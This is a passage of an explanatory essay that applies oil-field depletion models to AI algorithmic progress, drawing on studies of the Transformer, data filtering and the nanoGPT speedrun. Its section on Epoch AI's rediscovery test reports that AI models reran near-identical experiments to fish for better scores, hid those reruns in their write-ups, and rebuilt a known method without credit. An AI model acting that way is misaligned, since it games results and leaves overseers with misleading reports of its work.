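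Other ideas give smaller gains as scale grows. Developers usually filter low-quality pages out of web text before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of the web and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low computation but the best at high computation, where there was enough to train on the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), no filter might become the best choice at around 10^30 operations. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a milder version of this pattern even when models train on each text only once. Keeping only the best 3% of documents worked best for small training runs, but looser filters overtook it as runs grew.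 Depending on the scale of the training runs, the same filter could count as a large idea in one record and a small or even harmful one in another.

### Counting and dating ideas

Ideas lack the boundaries that wells and surveys can usually establish between oil fields. The Transformer combined several techniques, and an analyst could list it as one idea or as half a dozen. This choice can make discoveries appear to shrink over time, because historians tend to remember old work as a few breakthroughs and recent work as many separate papers. Three twofold gains listed separately look much smaller than one eightfold gain, although they multiply to the same total.

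A workable rule is to count anything developers adopted as a unit as one discovery. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) roughly follows this rule, listing 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. The list omits once-useful ideas that later work replaced, so it probably undercounts early discoveries.

Discovery dates are also hard to assign. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) traces each innovation to the earliest publication that introduced it. By that rule, mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, dates to 1991. But researchers applied it to large language models in 2017, and many developers adopted it only in the 2020s, so it could fall at either end of the curve depending on which date is used.

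The record also lacks ideas that companies keep secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared across the industry produced a 7.5-fold gain, but some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others with small models, and efficiency could differ by a factor of 40 even within one company. Mertens and colleagues can't say which ideas explain these differences, and some of the differences come from specialised training or better data rather than secret methods. If companies publish less than they used to, the later part of the public record will be missing ideas. Oil companies mostly left out small finds, but an AI company has the most reason to hide a large one, so secrecy could easily create a false decline.

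### Measuring the search

The sampling model needs only the order of finds to estimate how their size shrinks, but the slope of a creaming curve depends on what the horizontal axis measures. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) counts people in occupations relevant to AI research. Barnett instead added up the computation used in the experiments that each innovation's paper reported. This total grew 2.53-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation.

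The same discoveries can look like steady progress when plotted against time and severe creaming when plotted against computation. Suppose researchers find one doubling of efficiency every year for five years. The curve is a straight line when plotted against time. But if the computation used for experiments grows 2.53-fold a year, the yield per unit of computation in the fifth year is about a fortieth of what it was in the first.

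Neither measure is as good as a count of wildcats. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the AI equivalent of dry holes. Experiments have also become larger, so a growing total may reflect bigger tests rather than more of them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that a narrow measure of effort usually grows faster than a broad one in a new field, because it starts from a lower base. When they tried to fit models of research progress, they often found that no measure of effort did significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference.

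Their chess example shows how drawing the boundary of the search too narrowly can mislead. Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved in small steps for years, became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Most of the search behind this gain had taken place in other fields, so counting only the hours spent on Stockfish would make it look like an unusually lucky find.

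### Drawing the plays

The Stockfish jump also raises the question of which ideas belong in one play. Barnett sorts innovations into six groups, including model architecture, training methods and ways to run many chips together. Byrnes proposes five groups: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long texts, adjustments to particular hardware, better data, and changes that efficiency doesn't measure well, such as learning from human feedback.

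Byrnes's hardware group shows why the split is useful. Engineers can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, so the gains from using more of it must run out. But each new generation of chips requires the same work again, and an analyst who pooled all the rounds might conclude that the supply of gains was endless. The analyst could also count the same progress twice by treating this work as a gain in efficiency when the faster chips are already counted as extra computation.

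Where the analyst places the Transformer matters most. It could be the largest find in a long search for better network designs, in which case everything found since in that play is far smaller. If it instead opened a new play of Transformer improvements, the analyst should leave it out when estimating how the later improvements shrink.

### The ideas in date order

Here are seven ideas that Gundlach and colleagues tested or calculated, with approximate dates of first publication:

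| Year | Idea | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Adam, a method for adjusting parameters during training | 1.67 |
| 2017 | Transformer | 352 (at 2023 scale) |
| 2019 or earlier | Normalization before each layer's main operation | 1.87 |
| 2019 | RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| 2020 | SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| 2021 | Rotary encoding, a way to mark the order of words | 1.44 |
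| 2022 | Chinchilla correction | 3.7 (at 2023 scale) |

Plotted in doublings, the record looks like a creaming curve, with one enormous step near the start and small ones afterwards. The gains are very unequal, as the sizes of oil fields are.

It is much weaker evidence that large ideas come first. If the seven ideas had arrived in random order, there would still have been a two-in-seven chance that the largest came first or second. The starting point also favours an early giant, because Gundlach and colleagues chose LSTMs as their baseline and did not test the ideas that had made LSTMs work. The gains after 2017 do not decline, and the largest of them came last.

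Seven ideas are too few to estimate a discoverability exponent, let alone how many ideas remain. Either estimate would require a longer record based on one consistent test, such as the public contest to train the small model nanoGPT as quickly as possible.

### Disputes over the breakdown

The Transformer's large share depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with at most about 10^17 operations and extended the trend to 10^22 and beyond. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) calls this extrapolation heroic. Ho, who wrote it and was also lead author on the 22,000-fold estimate, still thinks growth with scale is an important part of the explanation.

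Small changes in the fitted lines greatly change the total. If the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents is made 25% larger or smaller, the 3,360-fold total can fall to 485 or rise to about 36,000, even with the lines held fixed at 10^16 operations. The central estimate has changed too, as Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 for the same period in a conference abstract. They also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. The two large ideas accounted for most of the doublings in every variation they tried, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

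Byrnes also objects that the first version explained nearly all of the estimate by Ho and colleagues while leaving out methods for long texts, which should have explained some of it. Some figure in the first version was therefore probably too large. The revised version has a lower total, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap that the missing ideas could help explain.

Mixture-of-experts may be a third idea whose gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant gain of 2, based on earlier studies. Forethought cites two papers that both find the gain rises with computation, though they disagree about its size. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates 20 at 10^20.

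### Gains from data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that better data accounted for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with combinations of methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better methods gave a 3.7-fold gain.

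That is 3.6 doublings against 1.9, so about two thirds of the progress came from data. The comparison starts after the Transformer and uses scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of loss, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, but multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement. The combined improvement they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. They also suspect that better data matters less for larger models, as the results on filtering suggest.

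An analyst who ignores training data can easily credit its effects to something else. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares three public datasets on which Nvidia had trained similar models with equal budgets. The models' average scores ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, a larger difference than the gain from the new network component that the paper tests. Training a small model on the output of a larger one also distorts the record. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model called BERT with about 3% of the training computation. That looks like a 33-fold discovery only if the analyst leaves out the computation used to train BERT.

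Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is even harder to place on the curve. It includes rewarding models for reaching correct answers after long written reasoning, which developers began to do on a large scale in 2024. Ho and Berg estimate the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10-fold, or 3.3 doublings, on tests of science and mathematics. That would make this method the second-largest idea on the list, ahead of the Chinchilla correction, but it arrived after the record by Gundlach and colleagues ends.

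The figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because reasoning models also use much more computation each time they answer a question. Their gain may also depend on scale. Forethought thinks this is likely, since a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from rewards, but knows of no experiment that measures the effect. Millidge similarly gives better data part of the credit for reinforcement learning starting to work, because the data had already made the underlying models good enough to earn some rewards.

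## Testing whether large AI ideas are found first

Depletion makes large, late jumps in AI unlikely only if the discoverability exponent is well above zero for ideas, as it seems to be for oil. Large oil fields are easier to hit because they usually cover more ground. Ideas have no physical area, so any link between their size and how easily they are found has to come from how researchers search.

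### What could make large ideas easy to find

Experimental noise is the most obvious candidate. Two training runs of the same method end with slightly different results, because each starts from random values, so researchers can mistake a small real improvement for luck. Suppose they try each idea in a single run and accept it only if chance alone would produce so good a result less than 1% of the time. The odds of accepting an idea then depend on how large its gain is compared with the usual variation between runs:

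| Gain ÷ usual variation between runs | Chance of accepting the idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 8 | almost 100% |

Doubling the gain from 1 to 2 makes acceptance four times as likely, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. Doubling it from 4 to 8 makes almost no difference, so the exponent there is close to zero. Noise therefore explains why researchers overlook small ideas, but not why they would find an enormous idea before a large one.

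Modern experiments can detect small improvements. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), three Yale students describe setting a record in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They ran each idea eight times and treated differences in loss below about 0.0014 as undetectable. Simply shortening training by 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by about 0.0037. At that ratio, the smallest detectable improvement was equivalent to saving about 0.6 seconds of an 80-second run, or less than 1%. Improvements of 10% and 50% would both have been unmistakable.

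Researchers also choose what to try, and they presumably start with whatever looks most promising. If they could accurately guess the size of each idea, they would find ideas in order from largest to smallest, as skilled geologists would with oil fields. Their guesses don't seem very accurate. The students tried a couple of dozen ideas, mostly from recent papers and conversations with AI models, and most made training worse.

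The closest equivalent to an oil field's area may be the range of versions in which an idea works. If an idea helps even when implemented carelessly, a researcher who tries something similar will probably notice. An idea that works only with the right settings is easy to miss, however large the gain. Ideas with large gains are plausibly less sensitive to careless implementation than ideas with small gains, but nobody seems to have measured this.

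### What could hide them

Muon, the speedrun's best-known invention, was easier to miss than its success suggests. It is an optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and it evens out each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate. The textbook way to do this is slow, and Muon would have been useless with it, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's project page, which Keller Jordan and other contributors maintain. Muon became practical because another researcher sent Jordan's group a draft paper that pointed them to a fast approximation. Someone who had the same idea a year earlier, without the approximation, could have tested it and reasonably given up.

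An idea that replaces part of a working system is also at a disadvantage, because the existing part has had months of tuning and the replacement has had none. The Yale students ran into this repeatedly. Several of the optimizers they tried need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, but the whole run lasted about 1,440, so the test couldn't show how these optimizers would perform in longer training. The students' one success added something new without replacing any tuned part. Even that failed at first, and it worked only after they let the model learn how strongly to apply the change in each part of the network.

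The expense of large experiments can hide an idea more thoroughly. Anyone who had tested the Chinchilla correction in small training runs, for example, would have seen only a small gain. When an idea's gains grow with scale, how easily researchers find it depends on how large the gain is at the scale of their experiments. Researchers may also overlook ideas that are out of fashion, much as oil explorers avoided the ground above the Johan Sverdrup field for decades because their theories implied it wasn't worth drilling.

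These obstacles don't all change the exponent in the same direction. High costs and narrow targets would lower it only if they affect large ideas at least as much as small ones, and we can't settle by argument whether they do.

### The order of gains in the nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun provides dozens of discoveries measured by one consistent test, which the list of language model ideas lacked. Contestants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They started in May 2024 with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put the time at 1.4 minutes after 77 records.

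Training time is a reasonable measure of computation here. Gundlach, who led the earlier study of language model ideas, estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that nearly all the savings came from doing fewer operations, and that doing them faster contributed only a factor of about 1.1.

The size of each discovery is its log gain, the natural logarithm of the old time divided by the new one. For small gains, this is nearly the same as the fraction of the time saved, and dividing it by 0.69 converts it to doublings in speed. The 76 improvements that cut the time from 45 to 1.4 minutes have an average log gain of about 0.046. Muon, the second improvement, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a log gain of 0.23, or five times the average. This looks like a clear case of a large idea found early.

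But gains of that size were common at the time. Four of the first eleven improvements were larger than Muon, including one of 0.38 in October 2024 that combined four changes. The averages for successive groups of records are more informative:

| Records | Training time (minutes) | Average log gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 45 to 7.2 | 0.183 |
| 12 to 21 | 7.2 to 2.93 | 0.090 |
| 22 to 31 | 3.01 to 2.66 | 0.013 |
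| 32 to 41 | 2.66 to 2.35 | 0.012 |
| 42 to 81 | 2.35 to 1.36 | 0.014 |

Early gains were much larger than later ones. Of the 40 gains up to record 41, the 19 largest all came among the first 20. The chance of this happening in a random order is less than one in a billion. Many records combine several changes, but dividing each gain by the number of changes listed for it still leaves the first 20 gains about nine times as large as the next 20, compared with eleven times without this adjustment.

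After record 21, however, the gains stopped shrinking. The rank correlation between the order and size of the gains is −1 if every gain is smaller than the one before and near 0 if order and size are unrelated. It is −0.78 for records 2 to 21 and +0.09 for records 22 to 41, and its average over the next 40 records is slightly higher.

### A depletion forecast from January 2025

An analyst who applied the oil model when record 21 appeared would have badly underestimated the improvements still to come. In a gamma pool with a = 1 and a discoverability exponent of 1, the average find shrinks in a straight line to almost nothing. The first two groups of ten averaged 0.183 and 0.090, which would imply a pool of about 24 ideas, with four left to find and a total remaining log gain of only 0.1. Contestants made 60 more improvements by May 2026, with a total log gain of about 0.79. The more unequal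 pool with a = 0.5 would imply just under 40 ideas and a remaining gain of about 0.3, which is still much too low.

Noise could explain part of the levelling off. Contestants can't easily demonstrate gains much below 1%, so an average that starts near that level has little room to fall. Smaller improvements either go unrecorded or enter the table bundled with others, as uneconomic oil fields once did. But if noise were the whole explanation, records should have become rarer as the detectable ideas ran out, and instead they became more frequent. Contestants set 20 in the first eight months, and 36 between late October 2025 and early April 2026.

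More people may simply have been searching. The contest looked exhausted between 26 January and 13 July 2025, when three records together gained 0.016. The next three and a half months brought 17 records that together gained 0.235. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, none of 16 changes from this period saved more than about four seconds. Their main discoverer, who had been looking at language models for only six months, in free time, called them "pretty surface level" in a comment on the same post. Easy ideas had apparently been available throughout the stall.

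A few later finds were fairly large. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026), submitted in January 2026, gave the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring words and saved 5.6 seconds, including half a second from fixing a bug. The record then stood between 84 and 141 seconds, so the log gain was between 0.04 and 0.065. That is three to five times the average gain for its period and more than any single gain from record 22 to record 41, but much less than Muon's.

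### Imported ideas, rule changes and missing failures

The sharp early decline is weaker evidence for a high exponent than the odds of one in a billion suggest, because many of the early gains were not discoveries. Karpathy's program lacked several techniques that other researchers had already published. Cunningham and Shetty list some of the borrowed improvements, including a bundle of known methods that cut the time by 32%, a new software library that cut it by 30%, and an upgrade to existing software that cut it by 8%. Contestants could read about these beforehand and add the most valuable first. The order of these gains therefore reflects how well people choose among known improvements, which is a different skill from discovering new ones.

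The contest's track for a larger model, with 350 million parameters, is an extreme example. Its first improvement cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a log gain of 2.5. The next six gained less than 0.2 in total. The first gain was so large because contestants applied everything they had learned on the smaller model at once, though on a creaming curve it would look like the discovery of a giant field such as Ghawar, followed by much smaller ones.

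Excluding imported ideas leaves too few cases for a test. Cunningham and Shetty single out three deep human contributions: Muon in October 2024, a pattern of connections between layers borrowed from computer vision a month later, and a new form of attention in January 2026. The first two gained 0.23 and 0.08. Even Muon drew partly on earlier work, since its developers had worked out many of its details in a similar contest for image recognition.

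The rules also changed after record 21, when the organisers began timing ten steps they had previously left out and banned a software setting that had saved about three seconds. These changes raised record 21's time from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, and newer software raised it to 3.014. Without this correction, record 22 would appear to have made training slower. Records 22 to 25 probably missed the target loss by about 0.001, seemingly because of a change Jordan had made while re-timing, but the organisers let them stand. The gains from these four records add up to only 0.04, so the error hardly affects the overall pattern.

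A stricter rule forbids changes to the training data. In January 2025 one contestant reached 2.77 minutes by dividing the text into words and word pieces differently. That was a log gain of 0.077 over the record at the time, about twice the largest gain the organisers accepted from then until record 41. The contest excludes such ideas, and it also can't reward ideas that become valuable only in large models. Gundlach finds no idea in the speedrun whose benefit clearly grows with scale, as the Transformer's does. If most of the largest AI ideas depend on scale in this way, results from one small model can't show whether researchers find them early.

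The table of records also leaves out failures. The size test doesn't need them, but calculating the yield per attempt does. An AI agent that Karpathy set to improve a similar small model tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20, or one in 35. Together these cut training time by about 11%, an average of about 0.6% per successful change. Nobody has collected the same numbers for the contestants. If they needed, say, five attempts per record in 2024 and thirty in 2026, the yield per attempt would have fallen sharply even though the average record has stopped shrinking.

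On balance, the speedrun suggests that people find the big gains first when they improve a system that lags behind published research. Once they have caught up, the link between the size of a gain and when it was found is too weak to see in this record.

### Apples that hang at different heights

Cunningham and Shetty offer a model in which size plays no part. They imagine ideas as apples on a tree, with a human and a robot picking them. The human can reach every apple, while the robot, which stands for an AI agent working alone, reaches only those up to a certain height. The share of apples remaining is

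λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI effort, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which humans and the robot can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and, for the same money, picks them five times as fast as a human would. If each works alone on a full tree, the share of apples left is:

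| Amount spent | Robot alone | Human alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 61% |
| 1 | 60% | 37% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% |

The robot picks more apples than the human at first, but it never picks more than 60% of them, no matter how much anyone spends. A second identical robot would have almost no apples left to pick on the low branches. The cheapest plan is to use the robot until its next apple costs as much as one picked by a human, then switch to the human. With these numbers, the switch comes after spending about 0.2, when the robot has picked a quarter of the apples.

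If the next generation of robot is taller and can reach 60% of the apples, it immediately has an untouched layer to pick, between 40% and 60%. That layer is a third of all the apples left if no human has been picking. Progress therefore comes in bursts, one for each generation of AI. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother in practice, because companies release models often and people also use them as assistants.

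In terms of the alarm clocks used earlier for oil fields, every apple's clock runs at the same speed for the human, whatever the apple's size. For the robot, clocks on the low apples run fast and those on the high apples haven't started. The closest parallel in oil is a new play that opens when drilling technology improves. The two models lead to different expectations, assuming an apple's size has nothing to do with its height:

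| | Size-biased sampling | Apple-picking |
|---|---|---|
| Average find as one searcher continues | shrinks | stays the same |
| Finds per unit of effort | fall | fall |
| Effect of a stronger searcher | speeds up the same sequence of finds | opens ideas previously out of reach |
| Chance that the largest idea is still unfound late on | very small | the same as for any idea at its height |

Cunningham and Shetty did not design the model to forecast large discoveries, and its apples have no individual sizes. But if the model is roughly right, depletion does little to prevent a large jump from coming late. Such a jump would be most likely soon after a stronger AI system begins to search.

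The evidence from the speedrun is mixed. The average gain stayed level after record 21, which fits apple-picking better than size-biased sampling, but the early decline does not. AI systems are credited on four records up to March 2026. Cunningham and Shetty describe these contributions as shallow, citing savings of about 1.2% and 0.9% compared with Muon's 21%. That comparison is a little unfair, because by then the average record saved little more than 1%, whoever set it. In June 2026 a system from Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected by Backlist (2026). This log gain of 0.03 is larger than either earlier AI gain and about twice the recent average. We would expect this if stronger systems reach higher branches, but a single record could easily be luck.

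Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger experiment, in which two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. Over about 10,000 training runs, they beat the best human result by combining and tuning methods that people had already proposed, reaching the target in 2,930 steps instead of 2,990. In one round Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents made further progress after people had published new methods for them to build on.

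Prime Intellect also noticed that the agents discarded good directions too soon. They would test a new optimizer without first tuning basic settings such as the learning rate, see a poor result and drop it. The methods they dropped in the first round included a family that contains SOAP, yet both agents' best final combinations used a form of SOAP. Finding an idea can therefore depend as much on testing it carefully as on its size.

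### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

All of these records share the weakness that they include only ideas somebody found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI that starts from an idea known to exist. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked it to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one.

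Neither model came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. After similar training times, the figure drops to 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out.

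Any method with a gain similar to SDPO's would have counted, so the models missed every idea of that size that they could have found in the task. This is stronger evidence than failing to find one particular method, and it suggests that large gains are not obvious even to those experimenting on closely related problems.

Newer models fell short of the original SDPO result even though they probably had the paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several discouraging experiments, which is like drilling in a known oil field and recording a dry hole. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as thinking of them, remains a bottleneck.

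That still leaves the exponent undetermined, because it depends on how much harder small ideas are to find than large ones. If the models would have missed nine tenths of the small ideas too, large ones could still be relatively easy to find. Epoch AI also chose SDPO because people had succeeded with it, and we don't know how many human researchers had looked for something similar and failed. The result is even weaker evidence about human searchers, who may miss different ideas than models do.

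Epoch AI plans to repeat the experiment on a larger scale, which could measure the exponent, at least for AI searchers. With a few dozen hidden ideas of different sizes, all inexpensive enough to try, researchers could count how often models rediscover each one on the same modest budget. If ideas four times as large turned up four times as often, the exponent would be about 1, and if they turned up twice as often, it would be about 0.5. If ideas of all sizes turned up equally often, the exponent would be zero, and the largest ideas would be as likely as any others to be found late.

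## Testing whether the pool of AI ideas is fixed

Even if large ideas are much easier to find than small ones, large finds become unlikely late in a search only if nothing refills the pool. Every oil field in a play formed long before the first exploratory well was drilled, and finding one does not create others. Some economists think ideas run out in much the same way. Others think each discovery supplies material for new ones, in which case researchers could search for decades without emptying the pool.

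### Harder to find, or smaller when found

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for depletion. It treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one contributes. In the industries, products and firms it covers, research effort rose substantially while each researcher's contribution fell sharply. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. By the time of the paper, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of 6 or 7% a year.

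"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" concludes that they are, meaning that a given gain takes more effort. The creaming claim is that later ideas are smaller when researchers find them. The chip figures can't test this, because they count the people behind each doubling, and each doubling combines many ideas. The figures would be the same whether engineers now need 18 times as many ideas, each an eighteenth of the old size, or the same number of ideas with 18 times as much work on each.

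The alarm-clock model shows how much the difference matters. Take a gamma pool with a = 1, and suppose that the total gain from a unit of search effort has fallen to an eighteenth of what it was at the start:

| | Exponent β = 0 | Exponent β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ideas still unfound | 6% | 38% |
| Finds per unit of effort, compared with the start | 1/18 | about 1/7 |
| Average size of a find, compared with the start | the same | 38% |
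| Chance that an idea ten times the pool mean is still unfound | 6% | about 1 in 11 million |

An economist would measure the same fall in productivity in both pools. But when β = 0, the large idea could easily still be undiscovered, and finding it late would bring as large a jump as finding it early. Even a steep fall in output per researcher is therefore weak evidence against large jumps late on.

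Productivity can also fall without depletion. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) discusses the "burden of knowledge", an explanation that the economist Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher has to learn more before contributing anything, so people finish their doctorates later and work in larger, more specialised teams. In the creaming-curve model, this would slow every clock by the same factor. Finds would take more effort, but their order and sizes would stay the same, and the pool might still be almost full.

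The unit of measurement is also open to dispute. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the work by Bloom and colleagues, notes that chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made them more than 30 million times as dense. One further doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it isn't surprising that each doubling takes more people. Doublings are still the better unit for AI, where efficiency gains multiply, but anyone who claims that ideas are shrinking has to specify the unit.

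### Counting authors and references

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, looks for the burden of knowledge in AI research. It uses 5,186 papers from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-established AI journals and conferences. Using the same venues throughout was meant to keep editorial standards roughly constant. A second sample contained 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both samples, and faster among the preprints.

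Brendel and Schweitzer had earlier found similar trends in mathematics and economics. They counted only researchers' first publications, which reduces the risk that the trend comes from senior academics who collaborate more. The AI study did not limit its count in this way.

More authors and references per paper may indicate that each new idea requires more knowledge, but academic customs could produce the same trends. One reader replied that graduate students now have to publish more papers, and that collaborating is an easy way to do so. The reader also suspected that the number of AI papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. The author conceded that the original wording had been too strong and said the result slightly strengthened a belief that other evidence already supported.

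Neither count measures how much an idea improves AI systems. The Transformer paper had eight authors, so it would count as evidence of a growing burden, even though it introduced the largest idea in the record that Gundlach and colleagues compiled. The study is evidence about the effort behind each paper, but the ideas themselves could have grown or shrunk in size.

### Ideas made from other ideas

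The main argument against a fixed pool is that new ideas often combine old ones. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this observation and called it recombinant growth. In its simplest form, researchers create a new idea by crossing two existing ones, much as plant breeders cross two varieties. With n ideas, the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

so 10 ideas form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If one of the first 45 pairs works, researchers can combine the resulting idea with each of the original ten, which raises the number of pairs to 55. In an oil play, the same success would leave one field fewer to find.

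Recombination can refill the pool even if most combinations are worthless, which is the usual objection, as long as the field already has enough ideas. Suppose that one pair in 100 works. A field with 10 ideas will probably test all 45 pairs and find nothing. With 200 ideas, each success still takes about 100 tests but creates 200 new pairs, so the number of untested pairs grows. At this success rate, that happens once a field has more than 100 ideas. Whether recombination refills the pool of AI ideas therefore depends on the success rate, which nobody has measured for AI and which could fall as researchers use up the obvious combinations.

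Agrawal and colleagues allow for both problems. In their model, a researcher knows only A^φ of the A ideas in existence, where φ is between 0 and 1, and can combine any number of these at once. That makes 2^(A^φ) combinations. Most are useless, and researchers have already found many of the useful ones. In one version of the model, which matches a standard theory of economic growth, the number of discoveries is proportional to the logarithm of the number of combinations. With φ = 0.5, this gives:

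| Ideas in existence | Ideas one researcher knows | Possible combinations | Discoveries per researcher (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 400 | 20 | about 1 million | 2 |
| 1,600 | 40 | about 1 trillion | 4 |

The number of combinations rises about a billionfold, but discoveries only quadruple. Since the stock of ideas has grown 16-fold, each researcher now adds a quarter as much to it in percentage terms. The falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with a rapidly growing number of possible combinations. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help by finding relevant knowledge and predicting which combinations are worth trying, which would raise the yield without changing which combinations are possible.

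The pace of testing is a further constraint, so even a practically inexhaustible pool of ideas can yield very little. Weitzman thought that growth would ultimately depend on people's capacity to develop combinations of ideas rather than on the supply of combinations. The agent that Karpathy set to improve a small language model tried about 350 changes a day. At that rate, testing every pair from 1,000 ideas would take almost four years, and testing every group of three would take 1,300 years.

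### How refilling changes the size of finds

Growth in the number of ideas doesn't settle how large they will be. We can add it to the alarm-clock model by letting new ideas form while the search continues, each with its own clock. Take 100 ideas from a gamma pool with a = 1 and β = 1, and let one unit of effort be enough to find half of them. In the refilled version, ten new ideas with the same distribution of sizes form during each unit of effort. The average size of the next find, as a multiple of the mean size in the original pool, is then:

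| Search effort | Fixed pool | Refilled pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

The two averages fall together at first, and the fixed pool's average drops far below the other only later. In the refilled pool, researchers eventually find every idea that forms, whatever its size, so the average find settles at the average size of the new ideas. Large ideas are still easier to find, but in the long run this affects only how soon researchers find them after they form. The refilled pool with β = 1 therefore eventually produces finds like those from a fixed pool with β = 0. If sizes were lognormal with σ = 2, about one find in 64 would eventually be at least ten times the mean, and this share would not fall with further search.

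The record of the nanoGPT speedrun has roughly this shape, although noise and a growing number of contestants could also explain it.

Refilling the pool keeps finds large only if the new ideas are as large as the old ones. If new ideas average a tenth of the original size, finds will eventually shrink to that size too. Combining existing improvements can easily disappoint, as it did with the four Transformer refinements. But the Transformer was also a combination of several techniques, so combining can produce a very large idea, though we don't know how often.

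### Ideas that grow with computation

More computation can increase the gains from an idea researchers already have, as it does with the Transformer. The closest match in oil is a field such as Ekofisk, where water injection let companies extract oil they could not recover before.

Growth of this kind can sustain progress when discoveries are few, as growth in known fields has done for oil reserves. But it seldom causes a sudden jump, because the gain from a known idea rises only as fast as laboratories increase their computation.

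The same process also enlarges ideas that nobody has found. Suppose that an idea is useless at first but gains g doublings of efficiency for each unit of search effort, because computation is growing at the same time. Let β = 1, and let one unit of effort miss an idea worth one doubling 37% of the time. The chance that the growing idea is still unfound when it has reached a size of X doublings is

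e^(−X² ÷ 2g)

For a 16-fold gain, X is 4. The chance is about 1 in 3,000 if g = 1, and about 14% if g = 4. Researchers will therefore usually notice such an idea while it is still small and watch it grow. It is more likely to first appear at full size if computation grows quickly relative to the amount of searching.

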